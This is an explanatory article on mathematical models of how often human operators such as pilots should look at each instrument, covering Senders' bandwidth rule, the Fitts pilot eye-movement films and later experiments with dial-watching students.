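# How often should an operator check? Sampling models of instrument monitoring

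## Why monitoring an instrument is a sampling problem

Instrument monitoring means keeping track of a machine or process by reading its displays, as pilots and the operators of power stations and chemical plants do. Since the 1950s a few engineers and psychologists, including John Senders, Jaime Carbonell, Thomas Sheridan and Neville Moray, have built mathematical models of how often an operator should look at each display. They took the idea from communications engineering, where a receiver can rebuild a continuous signal from separate measurements, called samples, if they are taken often enough. In monitoring, a sample is a *look* or *check*, meaning one act of reading an instrument or verifying a machine's state. The time between two successive looks at the same source is the *sampling interval*, T, and the models are attempts to work out how long T should be.

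### One dial at a time

A pilot landing through cloud can see nothing outside the window and must rely on the instrument panel. It has a directional gyro (which shows heading), a gyro horizon (which shows whether the nose and wings are level), an airspeed indicator, an altimeter, a vertical speed indicator, a turn and bank indicator, and a cluster of engine dials. Gusts and the pilot's own corrections keep most of these readings changing. But the pilot can read only one dial at a time, because only the fovea, the small central patch of the retina, resolves fine detail. According to Moray (1980), in *Human Information Processing and Supervisory Control*, the edge of vision supplies useful information only about rate of change, so a pilot may notice a needle swinging there without being able to tell where it points.

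Looking at one instrument therefore delays looking at the others. In *Eye Fixations of Aircraft Pilots*, Fitts, Jones and Milton (1949) filmed the eyes of forty US Air Force pilots on approaches of this kind and counted about 93 looks a minute. The average look took 0.67 seconds, including the time to move the eyes there. Multiplying these rough averages gives 62 seconds, so the pilots had essentially no spare time and could look at the airspeed more only by looking at something else less. Eisma, Cabrall and de Winter (2018) explain in *Visual Sampling Processes Revisited* that Carbonell built his model on this fact. An operator who looks at one instrument accepts the risk that another will meanwhile cross its *threshold*, the reading beyond which the operator must respond.

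Senders, Elkind and colleagues generalised the point in *An Investigation of the Visual Sampling Behaviour of Human Observers* (1966). They treated attention as a single channel and the instruments as customers in a queue. If two dials need a look at the same moment, one has to wait, and the pilot may miss what happens on it in the meantime. This is hardly controversial for the eyes, but in 1966 it was an open question whether attention in general works that way. The psychologist Donald Hebb had pointed out that people seem to argue and drive at the same time. Moray mentions laboratory experiments suggesting that people can take in several things in parallel, but only under very special conditions, and never where the eyes had to travel far. The single channel is therefore a safe assumption for a large instrument panel.

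Automation makes looking a larger share of the job. In *supervisory control*, a person sets goals for an automatic system, watches it and steps in when needed. Moray describes an operator at a console whose displays span about 120 degrees from side to side, and he notes that a large power station may have thousands of displays and controls. As long as everything works, the automatic system does the controlling, and the operator essentially searches for any reading that has gone wrong.

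### What happens to a reading after the eyes leave it

A reading starts to go stale at once. How fast it does so depends on the instrument's *autocorrelation*, ρ(τ), which measures how well a reading now predicts the reading τ seconds later, from 1 (perfectly) to 0 (not at all). Suppose that a reading varies at random around its average, that its values follow the normal, bell-shaped distribution, and that their standard deviation is σ. At the last look it stood at a distance Y from the average. Senders and colleagues show that τ seconds later

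best guess of the reading = ρ(τ) × Y

variance around that guess = σ² × (1 − ρ(τ)²)

What the operator saw accounts for a share ρ² of the reading's variance, and the rest has arisen since. As ρ falls, the best guess of the reading moves back towards the average, and the uncertainty around it rises towards σ, the uncertainty there would be if the operator had never looked.

Their worked example is a signal whose autocorrelation decays exponentially, ρ(τ) = e^(−τ/α), where α is a time constant. In an invented example, airspeed varies around its target with a standard deviation of 5 knots and a time constant of 10 seconds, and the pilot last saw it 5 knots fast.

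| Seconds since the look | ρ | Best guess (knots above target) | Standard deviation of the guess (knots) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 5.0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 4.5 | 2.1 |
| 2 | 0.82 | 4.1 | 2.9 |
| 5 | 0.61 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| 10 | 0.37 | 1.8 | 4.6 |
| 20 | 0.14 | 0.7 | 5.0 |

After two seconds the look has lost more than half its value to the pilot, and after twenty it has almost none left. For an instrument with a time constant of 2 seconds, the losses in the table would occur five times as fast. Engineers usually describe this difference by *bandwidth*, W, the highest frequency (in cycles per second) at which a reading varies. The larger the bandwidth, the sooner the autocorrelation dies away and the more often an operator has to look. The best-known attempt to say how often is Senders' rule of at least 2W looks a second.

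How quickly a reading goes out of date depends on the shape of the autocorrelation curve as well as its length. An exponential curve drops steeply from the start, so the operator's uncertainty rises sharply as soon as they look away. A heavy needle that cannot change direction quickly has a curve that is flat at the top, so the last reading stays accurate for a moment.

How much the uncertainty matters depends on the threshold. If the pilot must act when the airspeed is 10 knots too high, there is about a 4 percent chance that it is over the limit exactly five seconds after the look in the table. If the same look had found the needle on target, the chance would be about 0.6 percent. The last reading therefore affects how soon the pilot should look again, but a rule based on bandwidth alone does not include it.

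Uncertainty also grows in much the same way when operators forget a reading or when equipment may have failed. Senders and colleagues point out that operators become less certain of even an unmoving dial as they forget what it showed, and they treat this growth in uncertainty the same as that caused by a moving needle. For equipment that either works or has failed, with a constant *failure rate* λ, the chance that it has failed τ hours after a check that found it sound is 1 − e^(−λτ). For an autopilot that fails on average once in 1,000 hours, that is about 0.1 percent after an hour. Unlike the wandering airspeed, a failed autopilot does not drift back to normal, so this probability keeps rising towards 1.

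### What a look costs and what ignorance costs

All the models weigh the same two things. If a look costs c and the operator looks once every T seconds, looking costs c/T per second, and longer intervals make it cheaper. Longer intervals also let uncertainty build up, so the expected loss from changes that nobody has noticed goes up. The best interval is the one at which a little more delay would save exactly as much in looks as it would add in losses. To find it, a modeller has to supply four inputs:

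- How fast the source changes or fails. For a moving needle this is its bandwidth or its autocorrelation curve; for equipment that breaks, it is λ.
- What a missed change costs. Senders and colleagues distinguish someone who needs the exact value at every moment from someone who is "check-reading", that is, making sure that the value lies within limits. The check-reader loses nothing from small errors far from the limit.
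- What a look costs, in time, effort or neglected work. For the pilot on the approach it is mostly the other dials.
- What the operator knows: the last reading, how the instruments usually behave, and the first three inputs themselves.

Some models leave part of this implicit. The 2W rule has no cost term because it assumes that the observer wants to reconstruct the needle's whole movement, and that aim already determines how much an error matters.

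The interpretation of a result most often depends on what the model assumes the operator knows. A *normative model* describes what an operator should do to get the best result, given stated aims and knowledge. A *descriptive model* describes what operators actually do. The same equation can serve as both, and in this literature it often has. Senders, for example, worked out looking rates for an ideal observer and then compared them with the eye movements of real people. Agreement supports the equation as a description. Disagreement is harder to interpret, because the people may have monitored poorly, or the modeller may have assumed aims or knowledge they did not have. Moray reports that people in experiments by Sheridan and Rouse fell short of Sheridan's optimum because they used less information for prediction than they could have. A modeller who included that limit in the knowledge input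 might call the same people optimal.

### Forty pilots and two explanations

The films of the forty pilots show how hard it is to work out where people should look from where they do look. Fitts and two colleagues at Wright-Patterson Air Force Base in Ohio made the films to help improve the design of instrument panels. They mounted a camera in a twin-engined C-45 and photographed each pilot's eyes in a mirror at the centre of the flight instruments, while a hood hid everything outside the panel. Each pilot flew two ground-controlled approaches, in which a controller follows the aircraft on radar and talks the pilot down. The camera ran for thirty seconds from about four and a half miles out and for another thirty from about one and a half. Thirty-eight of the pilots also flew in a companion study of approaches with an instrument landing system, the kind of landing the three men described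 in a 1950 journal article.

| Instrument | Looks per minute | Average length of a look (seconds) | Share of time (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directional gyro | 33 | 0.90 | 49 |
| Gyro horizon | 21 | 0.56 | 19 |
| Airspeed indicator | 18 | 0.57 | 17 |
| Vertical speed indicator | 6 | 0.47 | 5 |
| Engine dials | 3 | 0.88 | 4 |
| Altimeter | 5 | 0.39 | 3 |
| Turn and bank indicator | 3 | 0.36 | 2 |

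In one of its reports, the Wright-Patterson group took the frequency of looks at an instrument as "an indication of the relative importance of that instrument", and the length of a look as a sign of how hard the instrument is to read (quoted in Senders, Carbonell and Ward, 1969, *Human Visual Sampling Processes*). The films give some support to the claim about length. Looks at the directional gyro grew longer nearer the runway, from 0.85 to about 1 second on the second approach, and Fitts and colleagues suggest that the pilots were by then trying to hold their heading more exactly.

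Designers later applied the first half by using the group's results to put the most-viewed instruments in the middle of the panel. But it leads to an odd result, since the altimeter ranked sixth of seven instruments by share of viewing time while the pilots were descending. Fitts and colleagues suspected that having a safety pilot on board had made the subjects somewhat less anxious about flying into the ground.

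Eisma and colleagues describe a different explanation, which Moray proposed in 1986. In Senders' laboratory, the rate at which people looked at a dial rose almost in step with its bandwidth, so the pilots may have looked most at the directional gyro simply because it moved the fastest. On this view, pilots may rarely look at a vital instrument because it changes slowly. The two explanations have different implications for designers, and for instructors judging whether a trainee neglects a dial.

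The films recorded where the pilots' eyes pointed but not what the instruments showed, so we cannot compare the looking rates with the movement of the needles to tell whether pilots looked at an instrument often because it mattered or because it kept changing. The approach itself also mixes the two causes, because a pilot steering to a controller's instructions has a heading that both matters and keeps changing. A clean test would need two dials that move alike but differ in importance, or that are equally important but move differently.

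Clement, Graham and Best (1967) used the group's films of other C-45 flights (level flight, turns, climbs and landings by instrument) and estimated the bandwidth of each reading from the aircraft's dynamics. They found no single relation between looking rate and estimated bandwidth. Pilots looked at the main flight instruments at three or four times the estimated bandwidth, and in level flight they looked at the altimeter much more often than at the airspeed indicator, though the two had about the same estimated bandwidth. This is only weak evidence that looking rate depends on more than how fast a reading varies, because the original reports gave no speeds or altitudes, and the bandwidth calculation itself needed looking rates as a starting point.

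Their finding that is hardest to explain by either importance or movement concerns the cross-pointer, a dial that shows deviation from a landing beam and had no signal in routine flight. Pilots never looked at it when it was at the far left of the panel, but when an experimental panel put it in the centre, they looked at it about as often as at the engine dials. Position must therefore attract looks too, which makes the frequency of looking a poor guide to where an instrument should go. Later descriptive models accordingly have separate terms for how often an instrument changes, how much it matters, how easily it catches the eye and how much effort a look takes, whereas a normative model gives no reason to look at a dial with no signal.

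People use looking rates to judge operators as well as to design panels. Jarvis (2017), in *Concurrent Pilot Instrument Monitoring in the Automated Multi-Crew Airline Cockpit*, notes that accounts of accidents have called pilots' monitoring "inadequate", "ineffective" and "insufficient", although scientific knowledge of it is scarce. The disputed charge that people who watch automation are complacent is a similar judgement. Among the forty pilots, the total rate of looking ranged from 59 to 129 a minute, and flying experience did not explain the difference. An instructor could not tell from those figures whether the pilot at 59 was negligent or efficient. Comparing that pilot with the average of 93 would only show what was usual, since all forty might have been looking too seldom, or at the wrong dials. To judge that a person monitored too little, we first need to know how much would have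 been enough.

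## Senders' bandwidth model

Senders first put forward the 2W rule in 1953 and set out the full model in a journal article in 1964. Senders and colleagues reprinted the theory in a 1966 report for NASA, which wanted to calculate, before anyone built a simulator or a prototype, how much of a crew's attention a planned aircraft or spacecraft would take up. The rate of looking is not enough to calculate this, because some looks take longer than others. Senders therefore used the movement of each needle to calculate how many looks it needs, then how long each look takes, and finally what share of the observer's time the whole panel would fill.

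### The sampling theorem

Suppose a needle swings like a sine wave, ten units to either side of zero, and completes one swing every five seconds. Its frequency is 0.2 hertz (Hz, or cycles per second). An observer who looks once a second gets five readings per swing and can sketch the curve. An observer who looks every four seconds reads 0, −9.5, −5.9, 5.9, 9.5 and 0, and a needle that swung once every twenty seconds would give the same readings. This observer would infer a slow movement that never happened, an error engineers call aliasing.

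To avoid it, the observer has to look at the needle more than twice per swing, which here means at intervals shorter than 2.5 seconds. At intervals of exactly 2.5 seconds, the observer might see every peak and trough, but if the needle was at zero on the first look, it would be at zero on every later one. *Lecture 11* (Pauly, 2021) accordingly states the sampling theorem with a strict inequality. If a signal's bandwidth is below B, samples taken at any rate above 2B are enough to reconstruct it exactly.

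The theorem also covers needles that move irregularly, because any such movement is a sum of sine waves of different frequencies. If none of them is faster than W, a looking rate that is high enough for the fastest is high enough for the rest. Jerri (1977) explains in a review of the subject that the samples can then replace the continuous signal without any loss of information. Senders imagined an ideal observer who wants to reconstruct each needle's whole movement in this way, and who must therefore look at least 2W times a second. (He allowed a rate of exactly 2W, which fails only if the movement has a component at exactly the frequency W.)

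The reconstruction uses readings from both sides of each moment, so the observer can complete it only afterwards. In the meantime the observer knows much less. If a needle's movement has equal power at all frequencies up to W, its autocorrelation is

ρ(τ) = sin(2πWτ) / (2πWτ)

Halfway between two looks at the 2W rate, ρ is 0.64, and the last reading accounts for about 41 percent of the needle's variance. By the time the next look is due, ρ has dropped to zero, so the observer knows no more about the needle's position than someone who has never looked at it. This is a problem for an observer who must respond as soon as the needle crosses a limit, but not for one compiling a record.

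### From looks to workload

A needle can point to infinitely many positions, so reading one exactly would mean taking in an infinite amount of information. Senders therefore had to specify how large an error the observer may make. He took his formula from Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, who measured information in bits. (One bit settles a choice between two equally likely possibilities.)

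information rate = W × log₂(A²/E²) = 2W × log₂(A/E) bits per second

Here A is the root-mean-square amplitude of the needle's movement, and E is the root-mean-square error that the observer may make. If the needle varies around zero, A equals its standard deviation σ. The formula is exact for random noise with equal power across the band, and gives an upper limit for other signals of the same power and bandwidth.

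Dividing the information rate by 2W looks per second leaves log₂(A/E) bits for each look. The observer therefore looks at a rate that depends only on the needle's bandwidth and must take in an amount of information per look that depends only on the accuracy required.

To turn bits into seconds, Senders relied on experiments by the psychologists Hick and Hyman. They had found that people take longer to react to a stimulus that carries more information, and that in some conditions the increase is linear. Senders assumed that the observer takes in information at a fixed rate, so that

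length of a look = K × log₂(A/E) + C seconds

where K is the time needed per bit, and C covers moving the eyes and the shortest possible look. Senders and colleagues later took 0.2 seconds per bit as a reasonable value for K. If C is 0.1 seconds, a look that must be accurate to about a third of the needle's amplitude (A/E = 2.8, or 1.5 bits) lasts 0.4 seconds, and one with A/E = 8 lasts 0.7 seconds. Multiplying the length of a look by the number of looks gives the load that one instrument puts on the observer:

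share of time = 2W × [K × log₂(A/E) + C]

Above the 2W rate, successive readings are correlated, so each look provides less new information and the total per second stays the same. But every look also takes a fixed time C, so looking more often takes more time overall. Of the rates that preserve the signal, 2W is therefore both the lowest and the one that takes the least time.

A panel's load is the sum of its instruments' shares of the observer's time. Senders and colleagues used this to design a task that would occupy an observer almost completely. Their six dials had bandwidths adding up to 1.20 Hz, which requires 2.4 looks a second. Senders averaged all the experiments he knew of and estimated that a look takes about 0.40 seconds, including the time to move the eyes. An observer can therefore make at most 2.5 looks a second, and the six dials fill 96 percent of the available time.

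| Bandwidth (Hz) | Looks per second | Seconds between looks | Share of time (percent) | Share of all looks, p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.06 | 16.7 | 2.4 | 0.025 |
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 10.0 | 4.0 | 0.042 |
| 0.12 | 0.24 | 4.2 | 9.6 | 0.100 |
| 0.20 | 0.40 | 2.5 | 16.0 | 0.167 |
| 0.32 | 0.64 | 1.6 | 25.6 | 0.267 |
| 0.48 | 0.96 | 1.0 | 38.4 | 0.400 |
| Total: 1.20 | 2.40 | | 96.0 | 1.000 |

Senders proposed that designers use the same sum to decide whether a panel has room for another instrument. The designer estimates the new dial's bandwidth and amplitude from knowledge of the system, sets the permitted error by what the crew need to do, and adds the dial if the total load stays below 100 percent. On this panel, another 0.03 Hz dial would fit, bringing the load to 98.4 percent, but another 0.12 Hz dial would raise it to 105.6 percent. The designer could make room for the faster dial by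 permitting a larger error on another dial. With K at 0.2 seconds per bit, doubling the permitted error removes one bit from each look and shortens it by 0.2 seconds. Doing this for the fastest dial alone would free 19 percent of the observer's time.

The accuracy of the answer depends on the estimate of how long a look lasts. The forty pilots whom Fitts and colleagues filmed averaged 0.67 seconds a look, and at that length the six dials would need 161 percent of the observer's time. The calculation also uses averages, so it leaves out the queueing described earlier, which can delay a look even when the dials need much less than all of the observer's time.

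### Which dial comes next

The looking rates also predict how often the eyes move between any two dials. Senders assumed that the observer picks the next dial at random, regardless of the current dial, with a probability p equal to the next dial's share of all looks. The probability of looking at dial a and then dial b is then p_a × p_b, and the probability of a move between them in either direction is 2 × p_a × p_b.

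On this assumption the next look may fall on the same dial again, and a camera that films the eyes cannot distinguish two looks in a row from one long one. Before comparing the model with film, an experimenter therefore has to correct all three of its predictions:

recorded looks per second = 2W × (1 − p)

recorded length of a look = true length / (1 − p)

recorded share of moves between a and b = 2 × p_a × p_b / (1 − Σp²)

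Σp², summed over all the dials, is the probability that a look is at the same dial as the one before. It is 0.27 for the six dials, so the camera would record only 1.75 of the observer's 2.4 looks a second. The correction is largest for the fastest dial, whose recorded rate falls from 0.96 to 0.58 looks a second. Moves between the two fastest dials would make up 29 percent of all recorded moves, and moves between the two slowest only 0.3 percent.

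A designer could use these figures to put the dials with the most traffic side by side. They also give a baseline for testing whether operators scan in a meaningful order, since frequent moves between two dials may only reflect how often the operator looks at each. Senders expected logical scanning patterns to play a larger part when the looking rates are similar. With six dials looked at equally often, each pair would account for 6.7 percent of the recorded moves, so any strong preference would stand out.

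The corrections have two problems. They count C in full for a repeated look, although C includes the time to move the eyes, which don't move between repeated looks. Also, if Senders took his 0.40 seconds from films, as seems likely, the figure already includes repeated looks that the camera recorded as one. The true average would then be about 0.29 seconds, and the six dials would fill only about 70 percent of the observer's time.

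The random sequence also conflicts with the rule that produced the looking rates. The sampling theorem in its usual form assumes equal intervals between looks, but an observer who chooses at random will sometimes leave a dial for much longer than average. For the 0.03 Hz dial, about one interval in eight would exceed 33 seconds, twice what the theorem allows. Eisma, Hancock and de Winter (2020), in *On Senders's models of visual sampling behavior*, treat the periodic sampling model and the random constrained sampling model as separate. Senders and colleagues acknowledged that the 1964 equations give only the average interval between looks, not how much the intervals vary.

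### Reading the needle's speed

An observer who sees the needle move during a look learns its speed as well as its position. Senders and colleagues cite L. J. Fogel, who showed in 1955 that this extra information halves the number of samples needed. Specifying a signal of bandwidth W takes 2W independent numbers a second. A look that yields both position and speed supplies two of them, so W looks a second are enough instead of 2W. Eisma and colleagues illustrate this with a sine wave, which then needs only one look per cycle. Breinbjerg reports the same factor of two for periodic signals and notes that it matters most when something has to travel physically between the sampling points, as the eyes do.

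On the six dials, the observer would need only 1.2 looks a second. But on Senders' account, a look should last longer when there is more to take in. If the observer needs the same total information per second, each look must now supply 3 bits instead of 1.5 and lasts 0.7 seconds (with K at 0.2 and C at 0.1). The load then falls only to 84 percent, because taking fewer looks reduces only the total time spent on C. If each look still lasted 0.40 seconds, the load would halve to 48 percent.

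Human eyesight limits the saving further. Senders and colleagues point out that people detect fast movement more easily than slow movement, and that a slow needle may not visibly move during a short look. Observers could therefore use speed mainly on the fast dials. The predicted looking rate becomes W for some needles, 2W for others and something in between for the rest. This is more realistic but makes the model harder to refute, because it can fit a much wider range of results.

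### What Senders took for granted

The equations depend on several assumptions about the instruments and the observer, and few control rooms or cockpits satisfy them all.

Senders assumed that each needle's movement has a definite highest frequency. Most real needles have none, because the power of their movement tapers off gradually. The wandering airspeed in the earlier example, with its time constant of 10 seconds, is one of these. If we take its bandwidth W to be the frequency at which its power has fallen by half, W is 0.016 Hz and the 2W rule gives one look every 31 seconds. By then the last reading is almost useless for estimating the current airspeed. Senders and colleagues offer a better definition, which ignores the high frequencies where the signal's power is no greater than the permitted error and sets the looking rate at twice the highest frequency that remains. Reducing the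 permitted error then raises this frequency, so the observer has to look more often as well as for longer, and the required accuracy no longer affects only the length of each look.

The bandwidth must also stay constant. An analyst can handle some changes by calculating a separate load for each phase of a flight, but this does not cover the transitions between phases.

The model treats all dials as equally important. An analyst could represent an important instrument only by reducing its permitted error, which in the original equations lengthens each look without making looks more frequent. An altimeter and a clock that moved equally fast would get the same number of looks.

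The model includes the time each look takes but not the value of other uses of that time. At a load of 96 percent, an observer has 2.4 seconds left in each minute for the radio, the charts and everything else. C is also the same whether the next dial is beside the last one or at the far end of the panel. Since Senders and colleagues intended the theory for operators working at or near their limit, it does not predict what a person with time to spare will look at.

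The ideal observer forgets nothing, but a person watching the 0.03 Hz dial would have to remember a reading for nearly 17 seconds while looking at other dials about 40 times.

The model also assumes that the observer only watches. Pilots act on what they read, and their corrections change how the needles move. The bandwidth W then depends partly on how the pilot flies, which depends on where the pilot looks, so an analyst cannot simply measure W first and derive the looking rate from it. The sum over dials requires the instruments' readings to be independent, which they seldom are in a real aircraft.

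### Reconstructing the signal or checking the limit

In 1966, Senders and colleagues themselves raised a more basic difficulty. The 1964 theory describes an observer who wants to reconstruct the signal, but they wrote that "most real observers engaged in real tasks are not concerned with signal reconstruction". Most operators check-read instead. A test pilot who calls out readings during a flight is closer to Senders' ideal observer.

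Even the people in Senders' own experiments were check-reading, pressing a switch whenever a needle went beyond 40 microamperes in either direction. The needles represented nothing in the real world, so the experimenters had no natural way to ask for more accuracy on one dial than on another. At first they assumed moving the limit on a dial would have the same effect as changing the required accuracy. They later called this a misconception, because a check-reader, unlike someone reconstructing a signal, needs accuracy only near the limit.

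Senders and colleagues explain why the results nevertheless came close to the theory. Their signals all had the same power (the same standard deviation), and all the dials had the same limit. Take two dials with bandwidths of 0.16 and 0.32 Hz. If their movements differ only in speed, the autocorrelation of the faster needle falls along the same curve as the slower one's, but twice as fast. After the same reading on both dials, the chance that the needle is over the limit also rises along the same curve, twice as fast on the faster dial. Whatever risk the check-reader accepts, the faster dial reaches it in half the time and so needs twice as many looks. Looking rates must therefore be proportional to bandwidth, as they are in the 2W rule.

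The proportion no longer holds once the powers or limits differ. Suppose two needles have the same bandwidth and the same 40-microampere limits, but one has a standard deviation of 20 microamperes and the other of 10. If their readings follow the normal distribution, the first spends about 4.6 percent of its time outside the limits, or nearly three minutes per hour. The second spends about a quarter of a second per hour outside them. A check-reader could almost ignore the second dial, but under the 2W rule would look at both equally often.

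When the dials have equal powers and limits, reconstructing the signal and check-reading both call for looking rates proportional to bandwidth, W. The reconstruction theory fixes the rate at 2W, whereas a check-reader's rate could be any multiple of W, depending on how far away the limit is and how much risk the person accepts. An experiment with matched dials that finds looking rates proportional to bandwidth is therefore no evidence that people reconstruct the signal. To test whether they do, an experimenter would have to give the dials different powers or limits and see whether the looking rates change.

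## Tests of the bandwidth model with people watching dials

Senders tested the model on two panels, ten years apart. On the first, looking rates rose with bandwidth slightly faster than the 2W rule requires. On the second they rose much more slowly, and researchers still disagree about why.

### Four dials

In 1954 Senders sat five undergraduates in front of four microammeters whose needles moved irregularly, with bandwidths of 0.08, 0.16, 0.32 and 0.64 Hz. Each student watched for an hour a day on thirty days and pressed a key whenever a needle crossed its threshold. A film camera in the middle of the panel recorded their eyes, and Senders analysed three minutes of film from each hour. Eisma and colleagues report that the average rates lay close to a straight line (the correlation was 0.98):

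looks per second = 0.05 + 2.44W

The four bandwidths add up to 1.20 Hz, so the 2W rule gives 2.4 looks a second for the whole panel, which is nearly a full load. The line gives 3.1 looks a second. The students looked at every dial more often than the rule's minimum, by about 50% on the slowest dial and 25% on the fastest.

According to Senders and colleagues, the students at first looked at the slow dials too often and the fast ones too seldom, but this tendency disappeared within about five hours. Their detection of crossings went on improving for about twenty hours, mostly without any change in how often they looked, so looking at the right rate was only part of the skill.

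### Six dials

For the 1964 NASA study, Senders and colleagues recruited five students in their last year at a high school near Boston. The students practised for about ten hours before filming began. They watched the six dials described earlier, which have the same total bandwidth as the four-dial panel.

The experimenters told the students that their bonuses depended on how accurately they counted crossings. But they assigned the bonuses, from 50 cents to $1.50 per pay cheque, at random and gave no other feedback, so a student who was neglecting a dial had no way to find out. The rates show what people settle into without feedback, which may be some way short of the best they could do. By the later runs the students had also been reading dials nearly every day for about two months, and Senders and colleagues suspected that they had lost interest.

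When Senders pooled the six-dial experiments in his 1983 thesis, the rates again lay almost exactly on a straight line, but a different one:

looks per second = 0.18 + 0.61W

The table gives averages from the first of these experiments. They cover only three of the five students, because the camera ran at the wrong speed for one and a dial failed for another. The corrected column adds the repeated looks that the camera missed.

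| Bandwidth (Hz) | Looks per second, 2W rule | Looks per second, recorded | Looks per second, corrected | Average seconds between looks, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 4.5 |
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 4.1 |
| 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.32 | 3.2 |
| 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.43 | 2.4 |
| 0.32 | 0.64 | 0.44 | 0.60 | 1.7 |
| 0.48 | 0.96 | 0.49 | 0.82 | 1.2 |

A shallow slope with a high starting point means that the students watched the slow dials too much and the fast ones too little. They looked at the 0.03 Hz dial nearly four times as often as the rule requires, and at the 0.48 Hz dial about 14 percent less often. Overall, they looked slightly more often than the rule requires, with a corrected total of 2.6 looks a second against 2.4.

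The gap between 2.44 and 0.61 is smaller than it seems, because the 0.61 line leaves out repeat looks at the same dial, which a camera cannot distinguish. An observer who followed the 2W rule exactly on these six dials, choosing each next dial at random, would have produced a recorded slope of about 1.17 instead of 2. Correcting for the hidden repeats raises the three students' slope from 0.64 to 1.34. The 2.44 line probably includes this correction already. It implies 3.1 looks a second, of which a camera would have recorded about 2.0, the same rate it recorded from the six-dial students. The fair comparison is therefore between 2.44 and 1.34, with the rule's 2 in between.

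### Why the slow dials got too many looks

Senders thought the students might have been overloaded. But people who are short of time should cut back on the dials that least need checking, and the students gave those dials the most extra looks. They also had a little spare time. In most of the six-dial experiments, they looked away from the dials for about 5 percent of the filmed time, long enough for roughly two-thirds of the looks missing from the two fastest dials.

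After filming one student for more than ten minutes, Senders and colleagues discovered that the 0.48 Hz dial had received no signal the whole time. The fault cut the looks her task required by 0.96 a second, or 40 percent. She spread the spare looks almost evenly, giving each of the other five dials between 0.19 and 0.29 looks a second more than the theory predicts. The slowest dial, which needs a look every 17 seconds, got one about every 3 seconds. So at least one person looked at slow dials more than she needed to, even when she had plenty of time. Overload might still explain why the others neglected the fast ones.

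Forgetting is a better explanation for the slow dials, because a student who is losing track of a reading has reason to look again sooner. The students looked at the two slowest dials every 4 to 5 seconds on average, though the rule allows 10 seconds for one and 17 for the other. The 1954 students also looked at their slowest dial about every 4 seconds. These rates are consistent with a limit on how long the students could remember a reading. A reluctance to leave any dial for much longer than 4 or 5 seconds would hardly affect how people watch the four-dial panel, because even its slowest dial needs a look every 6 seconds. It would clearly affect how they watch the six-dial panel, where the extra looks at the slow dials would have to come from the fast ones. However, a habit of sweeping the whole panel every few seconds would produce the same pattern, and Senders and colleagues did not test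 what the students remembered.

Reading each needle's speed as well as its position could have lowered the students' rates on the fast dials. It cannot explain why the students looked at slow dials more often than 2W. As Eisma and colleagues point out, it also does not explain why the slope differed between the two panels.

In one of the 1964 experiments, Senders and colleagues changed the 0.12 Hz dial so that it showed only whether the signal was inside or outside its limits, which removed all information about speed. If the students had been relying on speed, they should have needed to look at this dial more often. Three of the five looked at it much less and one looked at it much more. This counts slightly against the idea that they relied on speed, though a dial with two positions is also easier to read.

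Senders and colleagues also suspected that their signals, which they had made by adding sine waves, were more predictable than true random movement. They therefore repeated the experiment with signals from a noise generator and bandwidths from 0.02 to 0.64 Hz. The students complained that the new signals were much harder, and the share of time they spent looking away from the dials fell to about 0.5 percent. For the two students whose films the report analyses, the corrected slope was about 1.5. They still looked at the slow dials too often, but they neglected the fast ones less than before. Since the total bandwidth was almost the same as before, the looking rate must depend on how predictable a needle is as well as on its bandwidth.

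### Eighty-six novices

Apart from three small experiments by Fleetwood in 2005, hardly anyone repeated this work for half a century. In 2018 Eisma and colleagues showed 86 students at Delft University of Technology seven 90-second videos of six moving dials with Senders' bandwidths. The students pressed the space bar whenever a needle crossed its threshold. An eye tracker recorded their gaze 2,000 times a second, compared with 12 frames a second on Senders' film. The computer also stored every needle's position at the same moments, which Senders' equipment could not do.

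The students' only training was 20 seconds with a single dial. Senders had written in his thesis that the theory applied only to skilled people doing demanding work, but the students' results were nearly the same as those of his trained observers. The slope was 0.61 on the first video they saw and 0.68 on the last, with a starting point of about 0.20 looks a second. Their looks also lasted longer on faster dials, as the model predicts for recorded looks. This pattern had been uncertain in Senders' films.

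The average slope combines very different results from the individual videos, each of which had the six dials in a different arrangement. Eisma and colleagues ranked the arrangements by how far the eyes would have to travel to catch every crossing.

| Rank by eye travel (1 = least) | Bandwidths of the two middle dials (Hz) | Slope | Crossings detected (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.48 and 0.32 | 1.00 | 53 |
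| 2 | 0.48 and 0.05 | 0.84 | 51 |
| 3 | 0.12 and 0.48 | 0.65 | 48 |
| 4 | 0.12 and 0.03 | 0.50 | 48 |
| 5 | 0.05 and 0.20 | 0.38 | 47 |
| 6 | 0.32 and 0.03 | 0.66 | 50 |
| 7 | 0.03 and 0.05 | 0.44 | 48 |

The slope depends on which dials are in the middle, and does not fall steadily with eye travel. It was at least 0.65 when one of the two fastest dials was in the middle, and at most 0.50 when neither was. People tend to look at the centre of a display and avoid long eye movements, so they look too often at a slow dial in the middle and too rarely at a fast one in a corner. They looked at the fastest dial more than four times as often as the slowest in the first arrangement, but less than twice as often in the last.

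The bandwidth model has no term for a dial's position. Senders varied the positions of his dials to even out the effects of position but did not publish the arrangements, so nobody can tell how much they affected his slopes. In Delft, changing only the arrangement moved the slope from 0.38 to 1.00. The agreement between the slope of 0.61 from the 1960s and the Delft average of 0.64 is therefore less impressive than it looks, since different arrangements could have produced a different average.

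The students detected about half of all crossings, 48 percent on the first video and 51 percent on the last. A press counted if it came within half a second before or after the crossing. The students detected only 31 percent of crossings on the slowest dial, although they looked at it about three times as often as the 2W rule requires, compared with at least 47 percent on each of the other dials. A slow needle may linger near the threshold, making the exact moment of crossing hard to judge even for someone watching it.

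### What a straight line can show

Senders recognised that he needed to record the needles as well as the eyes to find out whether people use what they see to decide when to look again. The Delft recordings include both. The students were two to three times as likely to be looking at a dial when its needle was near the threshold as when it was 45 degrees away. They were also more likely to look at a dial while its needle was moving fast, towards the threshold or away from it. A slow dial drew about as much attention as the fast dials when its needle happened to move unusually quickly.

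Eisma and colleagues concluded that people sample conditionally, not periodically. Gaze on a dial whose needle is near the threshold shows only that the person was watching at that moment. Some people may have looked at the dial by chance, seen the needle close to the line and stayed to catch the crossing. But they would still be using the reading to decide how long to look, which an observer following the 2W rule would not do.

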